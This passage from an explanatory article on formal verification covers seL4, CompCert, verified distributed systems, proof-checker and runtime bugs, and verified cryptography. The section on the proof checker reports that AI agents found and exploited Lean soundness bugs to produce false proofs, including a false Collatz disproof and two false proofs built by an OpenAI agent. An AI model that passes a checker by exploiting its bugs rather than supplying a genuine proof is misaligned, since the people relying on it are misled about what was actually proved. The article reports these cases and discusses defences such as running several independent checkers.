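|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
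| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM by the usual ratio, but slightly less by the other measure. Ironclad needed the least by both measures, which is unsurprising because its developers used Dafny, where a solver fills in many of the proof steps.

Heiser has an interest in the outcome, as seL4 has the highest ratio in his table, but the sorting example holds regardless. His alternative is less well supported, because he has only six systems and a line of Isabelle is not equivalent to a line of Dafny. CertiKOS also covers concurrent code, which is much harder to prove, so its high figure doesn't necessarily mean its developers were inefficient.

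Even for a single system, the ratio of proof to code depends on which lines are counted. For seL4 it is 19 when counting only the handwritten proof and all the C code, and 27 when counting all 200,000 lines of proof and only the C code that the proof covers.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. After each change to seL4, the proof checker runs again and identifies the parts of the proof that no longer work. Klein and colleagues found that the cost of repairing them depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects:

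- Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to build and about a week to prove.
- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which the team added after proving a first version, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove.
- A faster way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke basic assumptions about how access rights come into being and disappear.

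One common kind of change disappears, as the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the proved code.

The proof grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and well over a million by 2026, while the kernel grew by less than half. Much of the added proof covers new properties, features and processors.

Moving the proof to a new processor happens in stages. The engineers first redo the invariant proofs, then the design and code proofs, and then the security and binary proofs. These stages can depend on separate funding. When Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof, presented its roadmap, the invariant proofs for 64-bit Arm had funding but the design and code proofs did not. Proofcraft is also separating the processor-specific parts of the proofs from the rest to make them easier to maintain.

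New features can go unproved for years. In 2017, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* listed real-time scheduling, which can limit each task to a fixed share of processor time, as a recent addition. In March 2026, Heiser still described the version of the kernel with this feature as unverified and expected its proof in 2027. Later in 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported that Proofcraft had proved that version's functional correctness on RISC-V, an open processor design, with 64-bit Arm to follow.

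### What the proofs cover in 2026

Coverage depends on the processor. The table combines seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the later news, and leaves out the real-time version.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | not listed |
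| 64-bit x86 | yes, except an optimised message path | not listed | not listed |

All these proofs assume a single processor core. On several cores, two parts of the kernel could run at once and change the same data, which the original design avoids. Proofcraft is working on a proof for a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

The proofs also leave out the start-up code, the handwritten assembly, and the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. They assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that the processor works as documented. More proof work could cover much of the software listed here.

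Timing leaks are harder to rule out. A program can sometimes infer another program's secrets from how long its own operations take. The official description of a processor's instructions deliberately omits how long they take, so it provides no basis for proving that such leaks are impossible. A separate analysis establishes an upper limit on how long each system call can take, but that doesn't rule out leaks. Even if writing proofs took no effort, ruling them out would still require a hardware model that includes time.

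The record suggests that the assumptions hold up well in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the proved code in more than 15 years of use, but small defects in every class of unproved code. In a US military research programme, attackers with full control of a Linux system on a helicopter could not escape seL4's isolation, although the same team had defeated earlier versions of the test vehicles.

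seL4 17.0.0, released in 2026, fixed security-relevant problems in configurations and code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them.

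## CompCert and what a proof takes on trust

The seL4 proof of 2009 was about C code, but a processor runs machine code. A compiler translates one into the other, and a faulty compiler can put a bug into a program that someone has already proved correct. The seL4 team therefore checked the compiled kernel afterwards. CompCert, a C compiler released in 2008, was developed mainly by Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria. Its developers instead proved the compiler itself correct, so nobody has to check the code it produces.

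Outsiders have since tested CompCert heavily and catalogued what its theorem assumes. Their work and similar studies of other verified programs give a good idea of which parts of a trusted base fail in practice.

### What CompCert guarantees

The main theorem, semantic preservation, is about any source program S that the compiler turns into code C without reporting an error. According to the CompCert manual, C then does something that S was allowed to do, or an improvement on it. For programs whose behaviour depends only on their inputs, Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives a simpler form:

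```
for all S and C, and every behaviour B that is not an error:
    if the compiler turns S into C, and S runs with behaviour B,
    then C runs with behaviour B
```

"Behaviour" here means the program's inputs and outputs, whether it stops, and whether it stops normally. It doesn't include running time or memory use. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can establish that CompCert is useful.

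The "improvement" concerns programs that contain an error, such as a division by zero. If the program never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then works. But once the source program reaches an error, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the compiled program does next. The binary search with the overflow reaches an error when it reads the array at a negative position, so the theorem doesn't apply to a run that does this. The overflowing addition itself is not an error, because CompCert's definition of C fixes its result.

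For a program without such errors, anything that someone has proved about the behaviour of the source code also holds for the compiled code.

### One pass, step by step

CompCert compiles C to assembly code in 15 passes, using eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and chaining the proofs gives the theorem for the whole compiler. Leroy explains the proof for register allocation in detail.

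A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots it calculates with. Register allocation gives each variable a register, or a place in memory if the registers run out. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once. Here is a small example:

```
     before            after             needed afterwards
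1:   a = input         R1 = input        a
2:   b = a + 1         R2 = R1 + 1       a and b
3:   c = a * b         R1 = R1 * R2      c
4:   return c          return R1         nothing
```

After line 2 the program still needs both a and b, so they must be in different registers. After line 3 it needs neither, so c can reuse R1.

The proof uses simulation, as the seL4 proof does, and needs a relation between the states of the two versions. Leroy's relation requires each live variable, meaning one whose current value the program may still read, to equal the contents of its register. Requiring this of every variable would be too strict. If the input is 5, then after line 3 a is still 5 and c is 30, but both are assigned to R1, which can hold only one of them.

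Before line 3, a and b are both live, so R1 equals a and R2 equals b. Both versions multiply the same two numbers. Afterwards c is the only live variable and R1 holds the product, so the relation holds again.

The general argument is similar. Any variable an instruction reads is live just before the instruction runs, so the variable's register holds the right value. When the instruction writes its result, it cannot overwrite another value the program still needs, because variables that are live at the same time never share a register. If the allocator had put b into R1 as well, line 2 would have overwritten a, and the program would have returned 6 × 6 = 36 instead of 30. Each step of the original matches exactly one step of the new version, with the same inputs and outputs, so induction extends the result to whole runs.

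Assigning variables to registers well is a hard search problem. Leroy wrote the search as ordinary, unproven code, then proved the correctness of a small checker that examines each result. If two conflicting variables share a register, the compiler stops with an error. The proof doesn't depend on how the search found its answer.

### Size, speed and users

In 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proofs 76%, so there were between five and six lines of proof for each line of algorithm. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) put the total at 50,000 lines and four person-years.

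seL4 took several times as much work. The projects are too different for a direct comparison, but CompCert had two clear advantages. Its developers wrote the verified parts in Coq's own programming language, so they could reason about the compiler directly, without a model of C pointers. And each pass needed only 1,500 to 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, with a relation that the other passes could ignore, whereas seL4's invariants concerned the whole kernel.

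CompCert's compiled code is reasonably fast. In Leroy's 2009 tests, it ran on average 7% slower than code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level, and 12% slower than at the second. It was more than twice as fast as GCC's code without optimisation. The current manual reports that it is about 10% slower than code from the much newer GCC 11 at the first level. CompCert still has no loop optimisations, so its code does worse on large matrix calculations. Adding an optimisation requires proving that it is correct, or at least that a checker for its results is.

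The company AbsInt has sold and supported CompCert since 2014. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced the compiler's qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could count their choice of compiler towards certification. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes Framatome's use of CompCert in systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency.

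### Checking each compilation separately

Leroy's treatment of the register allocator also works for a whole compiler, an approach called translation validation. After every compilation, a separate program called a validator compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the code only if it can establish that the two match. No validator can decide this for all programs, so some correct code will fail the check, as happened with part of seL4.

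A validator can have bugs too. But if someone proves the validator correct, an unproved compiler combined with it gives the same guarantee as a proved compiler. This can save a lot of work, since the validator may be much simpler than the compiler.

The seL4 team could have compiled its kernel with CompCert instead. According to Gernot Heiser, quoted in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), it didn't because CompCert's proof uses a different logic from the kernel's, and nobody could be certain that both proofs relied on the same definition of C's meaning. If the definitions differ, both theorems can be true without establishing anything about the compiled kernel.

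Framatome uses both methods. Its engineers draw a protection system as a diagram of blocks that pass signals to each other, and a code generator turns the diagram into C. An independent program then checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks whose results it uses. It accepts any order that meets this condition, because a diagram usually allows many. The checker shares no source code with the generator, so that one hidden fault cannot affect both. CompCert runs only if this check succeeds.

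### Where random testing found bugs

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

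This only works if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith must avoid undefined behaviour and ensure that the compiler's choices don't affect the result.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major open-source compiler. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

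CompCert also had bugs, but they were in unusual places. Six of the bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the verified passes. One affected a function that returns whether −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1 (true), but CompCert's code returned 0. CompCert had treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into a huge positive number. The front end had no proof at the time, and the bug reports were part of the reason Leroy extended the proof to C's integer conversions.

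Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field is too small for that number. The model omitted this limit, so the proof didn't rule out the instruction. The assembler, an unproved program that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected it before it could do any harm.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had found no wrong code from CompCert's development version. The researchers had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in optimisations, so this is strong evidence that the proof worked, but only for the features that Csmith used. Its random programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, recursion, function pointers or dynamically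 allocated memory.

About 90% of CompCert's algorithms now have proofs. The exceptions include the assembler, part of the front end, and the linker, which combines compiled files into one program.

### Defining C

The PowerPC bugs came from a faulty description of the target language, but the description of the source language can be wrong too. The C standard is written in English, while the theorem requires a mathematical definition. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a small program on which the two differed. It declares a three-byte array outside the main function and a four-byte array with the same name inside it. The line that declares the inner array also declares a third array, which should be as long as the array with that name. Under the standard, the name already refers to the inner array at that point, so the third array should have four bytes. CompCert used the outer array's length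 and gave the third array three bytes.

No proof about CompCert alone could have ruled this out, because a compiler that faithfully follows a wrong definition of C still satisfies the theorem. Leroy considered the definition perhaps the most delicate part of the trusted base. He suggested having experts review it, running it on test programs, and proving that it agrees with independently written definitions. CompCert includes an interpreter that executes its definition of C, so users can test the definition without compiling.

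### Where proved code meets the rest

A program that uses a network and a disk depends on much more unproved software than a compiler, which just reads one file and writes another. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and the proofs show that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense.

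They found 16 bugs:

| Part | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | an assertion in Chapar compared the wrong variable, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could pass incorrect programs if it received a signal from the operating system |

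None of the bugs were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. This is impressive because protocols are known to be hard to implement, and the researchers found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems that had no proofs.

Most of the 16 bugs came from a false assumption about neighbouring software. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message once, but the servers used UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could stop a server from ever seeing later updates. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands and didn't check for line breaks inside the data, so a client could hide an extra command in an ordinary request.

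One crash even occurred in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries. The function was correct in Coq's logic, where memory is unlimited. CompCert's theorem also leaves out memory use.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team didn't look for bugs in the operating system or hardware. Still, the faulty connecting code, specifications and scripts amounted to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, so they are a sensible target for testing. The researchers built tools that simulate lost messages, failed disk writes and similar faults, and these tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

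### The runtime

Proved programs also rely on a runtime, the code that allocates memory and reads files for them. lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent, Claude, tried to break the program in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it had known the code was proved. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours and a total of 105,823,818 runs.

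The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found a serious one in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can declare that its contents take up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 wraps the sum round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. This is the same mistake as in the binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

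The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that part. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the file declared it needed, without checking the number, so a tiny file that declared a huge size could crash it. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the declared size with the size of the actual file.

A mismatch between compiled code and its mathematical definition can affect proofs. Lean normally works out a calculation inside its logic, but an option called native_decide runs the compiled code and accepts the result, which is faster. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function for which the two disagreed. Given a request for one byte at an enormously high position in a text, the mathematical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole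 original. Together, the two results prove that an empty text is not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean lists the use of native_decide among a theorem's assumptions, so a reader who checks the list can spot it.

CompCert depends on a similar step, because a tool translates its Coq code into OCaml, another programming language, before anyone can run it. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in this tool that has led CompCert to produce wrong code. But they warn about the links to handwritten OCaml. A developer can declare in Coq that a constant is below 10, then link it to the number 11 in OCaml, and the tool will not report an error.

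### The proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's proof checker accepted the proof, as did nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

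The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's checker, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. According to their postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the checker builds a simplified auxiliary type for some recursive data types. In doing so, it dropped parameters that the original type's fields never mentioned, without examining them first. An ill-formed expression in one of those parameters could then be used to prove a contradiction. Lean normally catches these expressions earlier, but a program running inside Lean can skip that step by passing definitions straight to the checker.

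nanoda did examine those parameters. It had a separate bug, which its developer had fixed a week before, and the disproof exploited both.

On 21 August, Lean (2026) released fixes for several more bugs. In one, the checker kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal. If a equalled b and b equalled c, the checker concluded that a equalled c, even if it had rejected that equality when comparing the two directly. OpenAI's internal models discovered this bug, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two false proofs. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug. A further problem was in the runtime beneath the checker. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory, which made it possible to prove a contradiction.

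Critical bugs also occur in proof assistants other than Lean. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one a year in Coq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that people have found them in Isabelle.

How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé argue that Coq's bugs are very unlikely to have affected CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger one by accident, in a way that let through a faulty optimisation, with a fault rare enough to survive testing. This argument is convincing for people who want a correct compiler, but much weaker for an AI agent that tries thousands of approaches until the checker accepts one, because such a search can find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. After the Collatz episode, Lean's creator Leo de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs", according to a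 security advisory (Openwall, 2026).

### The processor

Every proof about a running program also assumes something about the processor. For an operating system kernel, the crucial assumption is that ordinary programs cannot read the kernel's memory. A typical proof assumes that the processor responds to a forbidden read only by stopping the program and handing control to the kernel.

Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in January 2018, broke this assumption on most Intel processors of the time. To save time, these processors started the next instructions before they had finished checking whether a read was allowed. They then cancelled the results, but the secret value had already affected which data was in the cache, a small store of recently used memory. A program could time its own reads to work out what was in the cache, and from that recover the secret. By repeating this many times, it could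 read the kernel's memory. Even a flawless proof of isolation could fail to hold on such a machine, because its model of the processor included neither the cancelled instructions nor the timing.

*Granite* (2026) describes a way to bring such leaks into the proof. Its contract for a processor specifies what each instruction does and what information the processor may leak while executing it. The contract takes about 700 lines and covers part of the RISC-V instruction set. A proof in Rocq shows that a circuit design satisfies the contract, so nobody has to trust the design. The proof still relies on models of the memory and the outside world, and on the tool that writes out the circuit in a language used for making chips. It cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the chip will never wear out.

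### Making the trusted base smaller

When two proofs share a definition, the combined result often no longer depends on that definition being right. For example, a mistake in one of CompCert's eight intermediate languages cannot make the final theorem misleading, because only the first and last languages in the chain appear in the theorem. Similarly, if someone proves a program correct against *Granite*'s contract, the combined theorem no longer depends on the contract being right. The xv6 proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, assembler or linker being correct, but it does depend on a model of how the processor executes those bytes.

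Berard and Kreckel's work for Framatome is a smaller example. CompCert left copying blocks of memory to unproved code in its last stage, and the optimising passes couldn't improve it. Reactor software does a lot of this copying, so Berard and Kreckel moved the expansion of these copies into a proved pass and used a search with a proved checker to merge neighbouring copies. The changes are meant to make the code faster, and they also leave less of the compiler to trust.

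The main remedy for bugs in a proof checker is to use several checkers. Two independent checkers rarely make the same mistake by accident. Similarly, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a random program. But the Collatz disproof combined two different bugs on purpose, so independence offers less protection against someone searching for bugs. The checkers also aren't always independent. Lean4Lean, a third checker, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the design. Even so, with every additional checker, a false proof has to exploit another bug.

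Someone also has to run them, which can take a powerful computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, describes how Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) does this for parts of its own checker, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But such a proof needs a checker too, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means users still have to trust some logic.

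Proof also cannot cover the two ends of the chain. CompCert's parser used to be unproved, and Leroy asked what one could prove about it, since the meaning of a program's text is usually defined by the parser's output. The developers later proved that the parser follows a formal grammar, and users now have to trust that the grammar describes C. At the other end, engineers can test a physical chip against its model but cannot prove that the two match.

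AI could do much of the remaining work on assemblers, linkers, runtimes and connecting code, since proving these correct mostly takes labour. People would still need to check the grammar, the definition of C and the model of the chip against the things they describe.

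## Why cryptography was verified first, and where its proofs stop

Cryptographic code is probably the most widely used software that anyone has proved correct. In 2019 the developers of one such library estimated that about half of the encrypted web connections browsers opened worldwide used its code. seL4 and CompCert have far fewer users.

Cryptography is suited to proof for several reasons. The specification is usually short and mathematical, and a standards body has often already published it. A typical function takes in some bytes and returns others, so engineers can replace it with a proved version without changing the rest of the program. Mistakes can also do widespread harm. Apple uses its corecrypto library on over 2.5 billion devices, and a serious bug there could compromise every app that depends on it.

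Cryptographic code also has to be fast, and the tricks that make it fast cause errors that tests often miss. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quote a bug report about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Certain sums in its multiplication code could overflow, although comments in the code stated that they could not. The first attempted fix was also wrong. Such errors still occur. On 29 November 2026 RustSec, a database of security problems in Rust software, listed an arithmetic bug in the fastest version of a popular library for Curve25519, which is commonly used to agree on secret keys.

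### Multiplying modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

Curve25519 does its arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by that number. The numbers are up to 255 bits long, but a typical processor works with 64 bits at a time. Programmers therefore split each number into five pieces, called limbs, of about 51 bits each:

```
x = x0 + 2^51 x1 + 2^102 x2 + 2^153 x3 + 2^204 x4
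```

The limbs are like digits in base 2⁵¹, and the code multiplies them as in long multiplication. This gives 25 products. The product of x1 and y4, for example, has to count 2⁵¹ × 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵ times. Since 2²⁵⁵ is 19 more than the modulus, it leaves a remainder of 19, so the code can multiply this product by 19 and add it to the lowest limb. The lowest limb of the result is then:

```
r0 = x0 y0 + 19 (x1 y4 + x2 y3 + x3 y2 + x4 y1)
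```

The same trick works with ordinary digits modulo 97, because 100 leaves a remainder of 3. In 58 × 76, the units are 8 × 6 = 48, the tens are 8 × 7 + 5 × 6 = 86, and the hundreds are 5 × 7 = 35. Replacing each hundred with 3 units adds 3 × 35 = 105 units, which makes 153 units and 86 tens, or 1,013. Both 1,013 and the full product, 4,408, leave a remainder of 43.

The limbs of the result are too large at first, so the code carries the excess from each limb to the next. It multiplies any excess from the top limb by 19 and adds it to the bottom limb. Each 51-bit limb sits in a 64-bit word, and the 13 spare bits let the code do several additions before it has to carry.

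Let eval be the function that turns five limbs back into one number. The theorem is then:

```
for all x and y whose limbs are within the stated bounds:
    eval(mul(x, y)) and eval(x) * eval(y)
    leave the same remainder when divided by 2^255 - 19
```

The bounds rule out overflow. If every limb is at most 2⁵², each product is at most 2¹⁰⁴. The formula for r0 adds the equivalent of 77 such products (1 + 4 × 19), so the total is less than 2¹¹¹ and fits in two 64-bit words. Bentley's proof of binary search did not include this kind of step.

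### Proving an algorithm once

Fiat-Crypto, the library that Erbsen and colleagues built, generates code like this together with a proof in Coq. Its multiplication algorithm works for any number of limbs and is proved correct for whole numbers of unlimited size. For a particular modulus and processor, Coq simplifies the general program into a sequence of additions and multiplications. A verified compiler then works out the range of each variable and chooses a word size that can hold it. For example, if two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is one more than a 32-bit word can hold, so the compiler uses 64 bits.

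This saves a lot of repeated work. An earlier project that proved multiplication code directly needed 27 times as many assertions for 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm and the reason it works are the same. Fiat-Crypto's general proof covers both, and its developers used the library to generate code for 80 moduli. The generated code was the fastest known C code for every operation they measured, and only handwritten assembly was faster, by a modest margin. Chrome and Android use Fiat-Crypto's code through Google's BoringSSL library, and Firefox has also adopted it, according to slides from a Lambda Days talk.

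HACL\* covers more of cryptography, including encryption, hashing and signatures. *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, is a retrospective on the Microsoft-led project, begun in 2016, that produced it. Its developers write code and proof together in F\*, a language that passes most proof steps to an SMT solver, and a tool translates the code into C. The team wrote some of the fastest routines in assembly and proved them with a related tool called Vale. About 245,000 lines of source, including both programs and proofs, produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which is less than two lines of source per line of output. That ratio is lower than seL4's partly because of the solver and partly because one generic proof can cover many generated versions. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all use code from the project. The team's assembly code for AES-GCM, a standard encryption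 method, was the fastest available, proved or not, when it was published.

libcrux, from the company Cryspen, continues this work in Rust, a language whose compiler already rules out many memory errors. It includes HACL\* code translated into Rust, and new code for two standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. A tool called hax translates the new Rust code into F\* for proof. Cryspen's *RWC 2025 Slides* (2025) give the size of its source as 16,000 lines of Rust, which become 28,000 lines in F\* before anyone adds a proof.

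### Proving handwritten assembly

Amazon's s2n-bignum contains big-number routines that engineers wrote by hand in assembly. Its proofs, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, cover the machine code itself, so users don't have to trust a compiler. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* describes similar HOL Light proofs for heavily optimised post-quantum code. The engineers also had AI write documentation for HOL Light's proof commands and then suggest ways to prove their theorems.

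Jasmin is a programming language close to assembly, with a proved compiler. Its users prove their programs correct in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for cryptography. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* reports that a Jasmin version of ML-KEM is as fast as unproved code for the same processors, and that engineers are preparing it for the Signal messenger's servers. Proving code like this correct is laborious because the optimisations obscure what it does. *Proving Faster Implementations Faster* describes a way to reuse a proof. Once one version has been proved correct, a tool treats it and a differently optimised version as circuits and checks that they are equivalent.

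Large companies have recently begun proving that code they already use is correct. In May 2026 Apple released proofs of its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code. Its engineers proved the portable C code correct in more than 50,000 steps, then proved that each handwritten assembly routine gives the same result as the C routine it replaces. In an early version of the ML-DSA code, they found a missing step that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong results without failing a test. Microsoft followed in July with *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026), which covers Rust code for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 in preview versions of Windows. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, where AI agents write many of the proofs.

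### Four claims behind the word "verified"

"Verified cryptography" can refer to any of four properties. Functional correctness means that the code computes what the published standard specifies. Memory safety means that the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Constant-time execution means that the code's running time reveals nothing about its secrets. Cryptographic security means that an attacker cannot break the method the code implements. The table gives each project's main proof claims.

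| Project | Correctness | Memory safety | Constant time | Cryptographic security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto | arithmetic only | no separate proof | uses only operations with fixed timing | no |
| HACL\* | yes | yes | proved for the Vale assembly | separate work on protocols |
| libcrux | many modules | many modules | source code only | no |
| Post-quantum code in HOL Light | assembly | C code | in progress | not claimed |
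| ML-KEM in Jasmin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Apple corecrypto | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | not claimed | tested | not claimed |
| Microsoft SymCrypt | ML-KEM and SHA-3 | Rust's checks and proof | tested | not claimed |

Verified code may need new proofs when it, or code it depends on, changes. According to the notes for *formosa mlkem*, a Jasmin version of ML-KEM, its developers recently reorganised the SHA-3 code it depends on and are still working on the new correctness proofs.

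### Proving that code leaks nothing through time

Suppose a program compares a secret code with an attacker's guess, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more bytes at the start of the guess are right, so an attacker can work out the secret byte by byte from the timing.

To prevent this, programmers follow a rule. Two runs that differ only in their secrets must take the same branches, access the same memory addresses, and use no instruction whose duration depends on a secret. If a secret bit determines whether the program needs a or b, for instance, the code cannot branch on it. It can calculate this instead:

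```
result = b XOR (mask AND (a XOR b))
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1, which selects a, and all zeros otherwise, which selects b. The processor does the same work in both cases.

Ahman and colleagues describe a program that automatically checks the rule for Project Everest's assembly code. It marks the secrets and everything the code calculates from them, then rejects the code if a marked value reaches a branch or a memory address. The team proved the checker correct, so they didn't need a new proof for every routine. The checker needs information about which parts of memory hold secrets, which is normally hard to work out, but here the functional correctness proof provided it. The checker also found a place where code taken from OpenSSL left secret data in memory after finishing.

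libcrux applies a similar rule to its Rust source. According to *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, slides from the OpenSSL Conference, this work uncovered KyberSlash, a flaw in several versions of the method that became ML-KEM. Their code divided secret numbers, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers.

A check of the source code can still miss leaks, because a compiler may recognise the masking trick and replace it with a faster branch. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledges this and says Cryspen offers no formal guarantee for the compiled libcrux program. CompCert's main theorem wouldn't rule out these leaks, because it doesn't cover running time. Jasmin avoids much of the problem because its language is close to assembly. Even then, the processor may have undocumented optimisations. Microsoft therefore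 analyses the compiled code for particular processors, looking for leaks not visible in the source.

### Security rests on an assumption

A perfect implementation of a weak method is still insecure, so cryptographers also try to prove that the method itself is secure. They do this by reduction, which means showing how to turn any fast attack on the method into a fast solution to a mathematical problem they believe is hard. For ML-KEM, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard. Cryptographers believe it is because years of attempts to solve it have failed, so the security theorem depends on the assumption that they are right.

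PQ Code Package's *ML-KEM libjade* combines a security proof of the specification with a proof that the code follows it. Protocols are much harder to verify because an attacker can send anything at any time. Project Everest started with more than 20 researchers and engineers and aimed to verify TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, within five years. They verified the part that encrypts data once a connection exists, but produced only a proof on paper for the handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. They never started on HTTPS, the layer above TLS. A later project, Bert13, used Everest's tools to complete a machine-checked security proof for a working Rust version of TLS 1.3.

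Unfinished proofs can still be useful. The Everest team found several flaws in the TLS 1.3 standard while it was a draft, and the flaws were fixed before publication.

### Where the bugs were in HACL\* and libcrux

Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the HACL\* developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unproved C that adapt the library to different machines.

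libcrux had a similar bug in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda found that the same starting value gave different keys on two computers. Some Arm processors lack a special instruction for SHA-3, and the unproved code that replaced it passed the wrong arguments. GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists the consequences as wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan had written the faulty code himself, and the newer Arm machines he tested it on never ran it.

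In *Verification Theatre* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software published a much longer list, with thirteen defects in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code and four were in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, had caused decryption failures in Signal.

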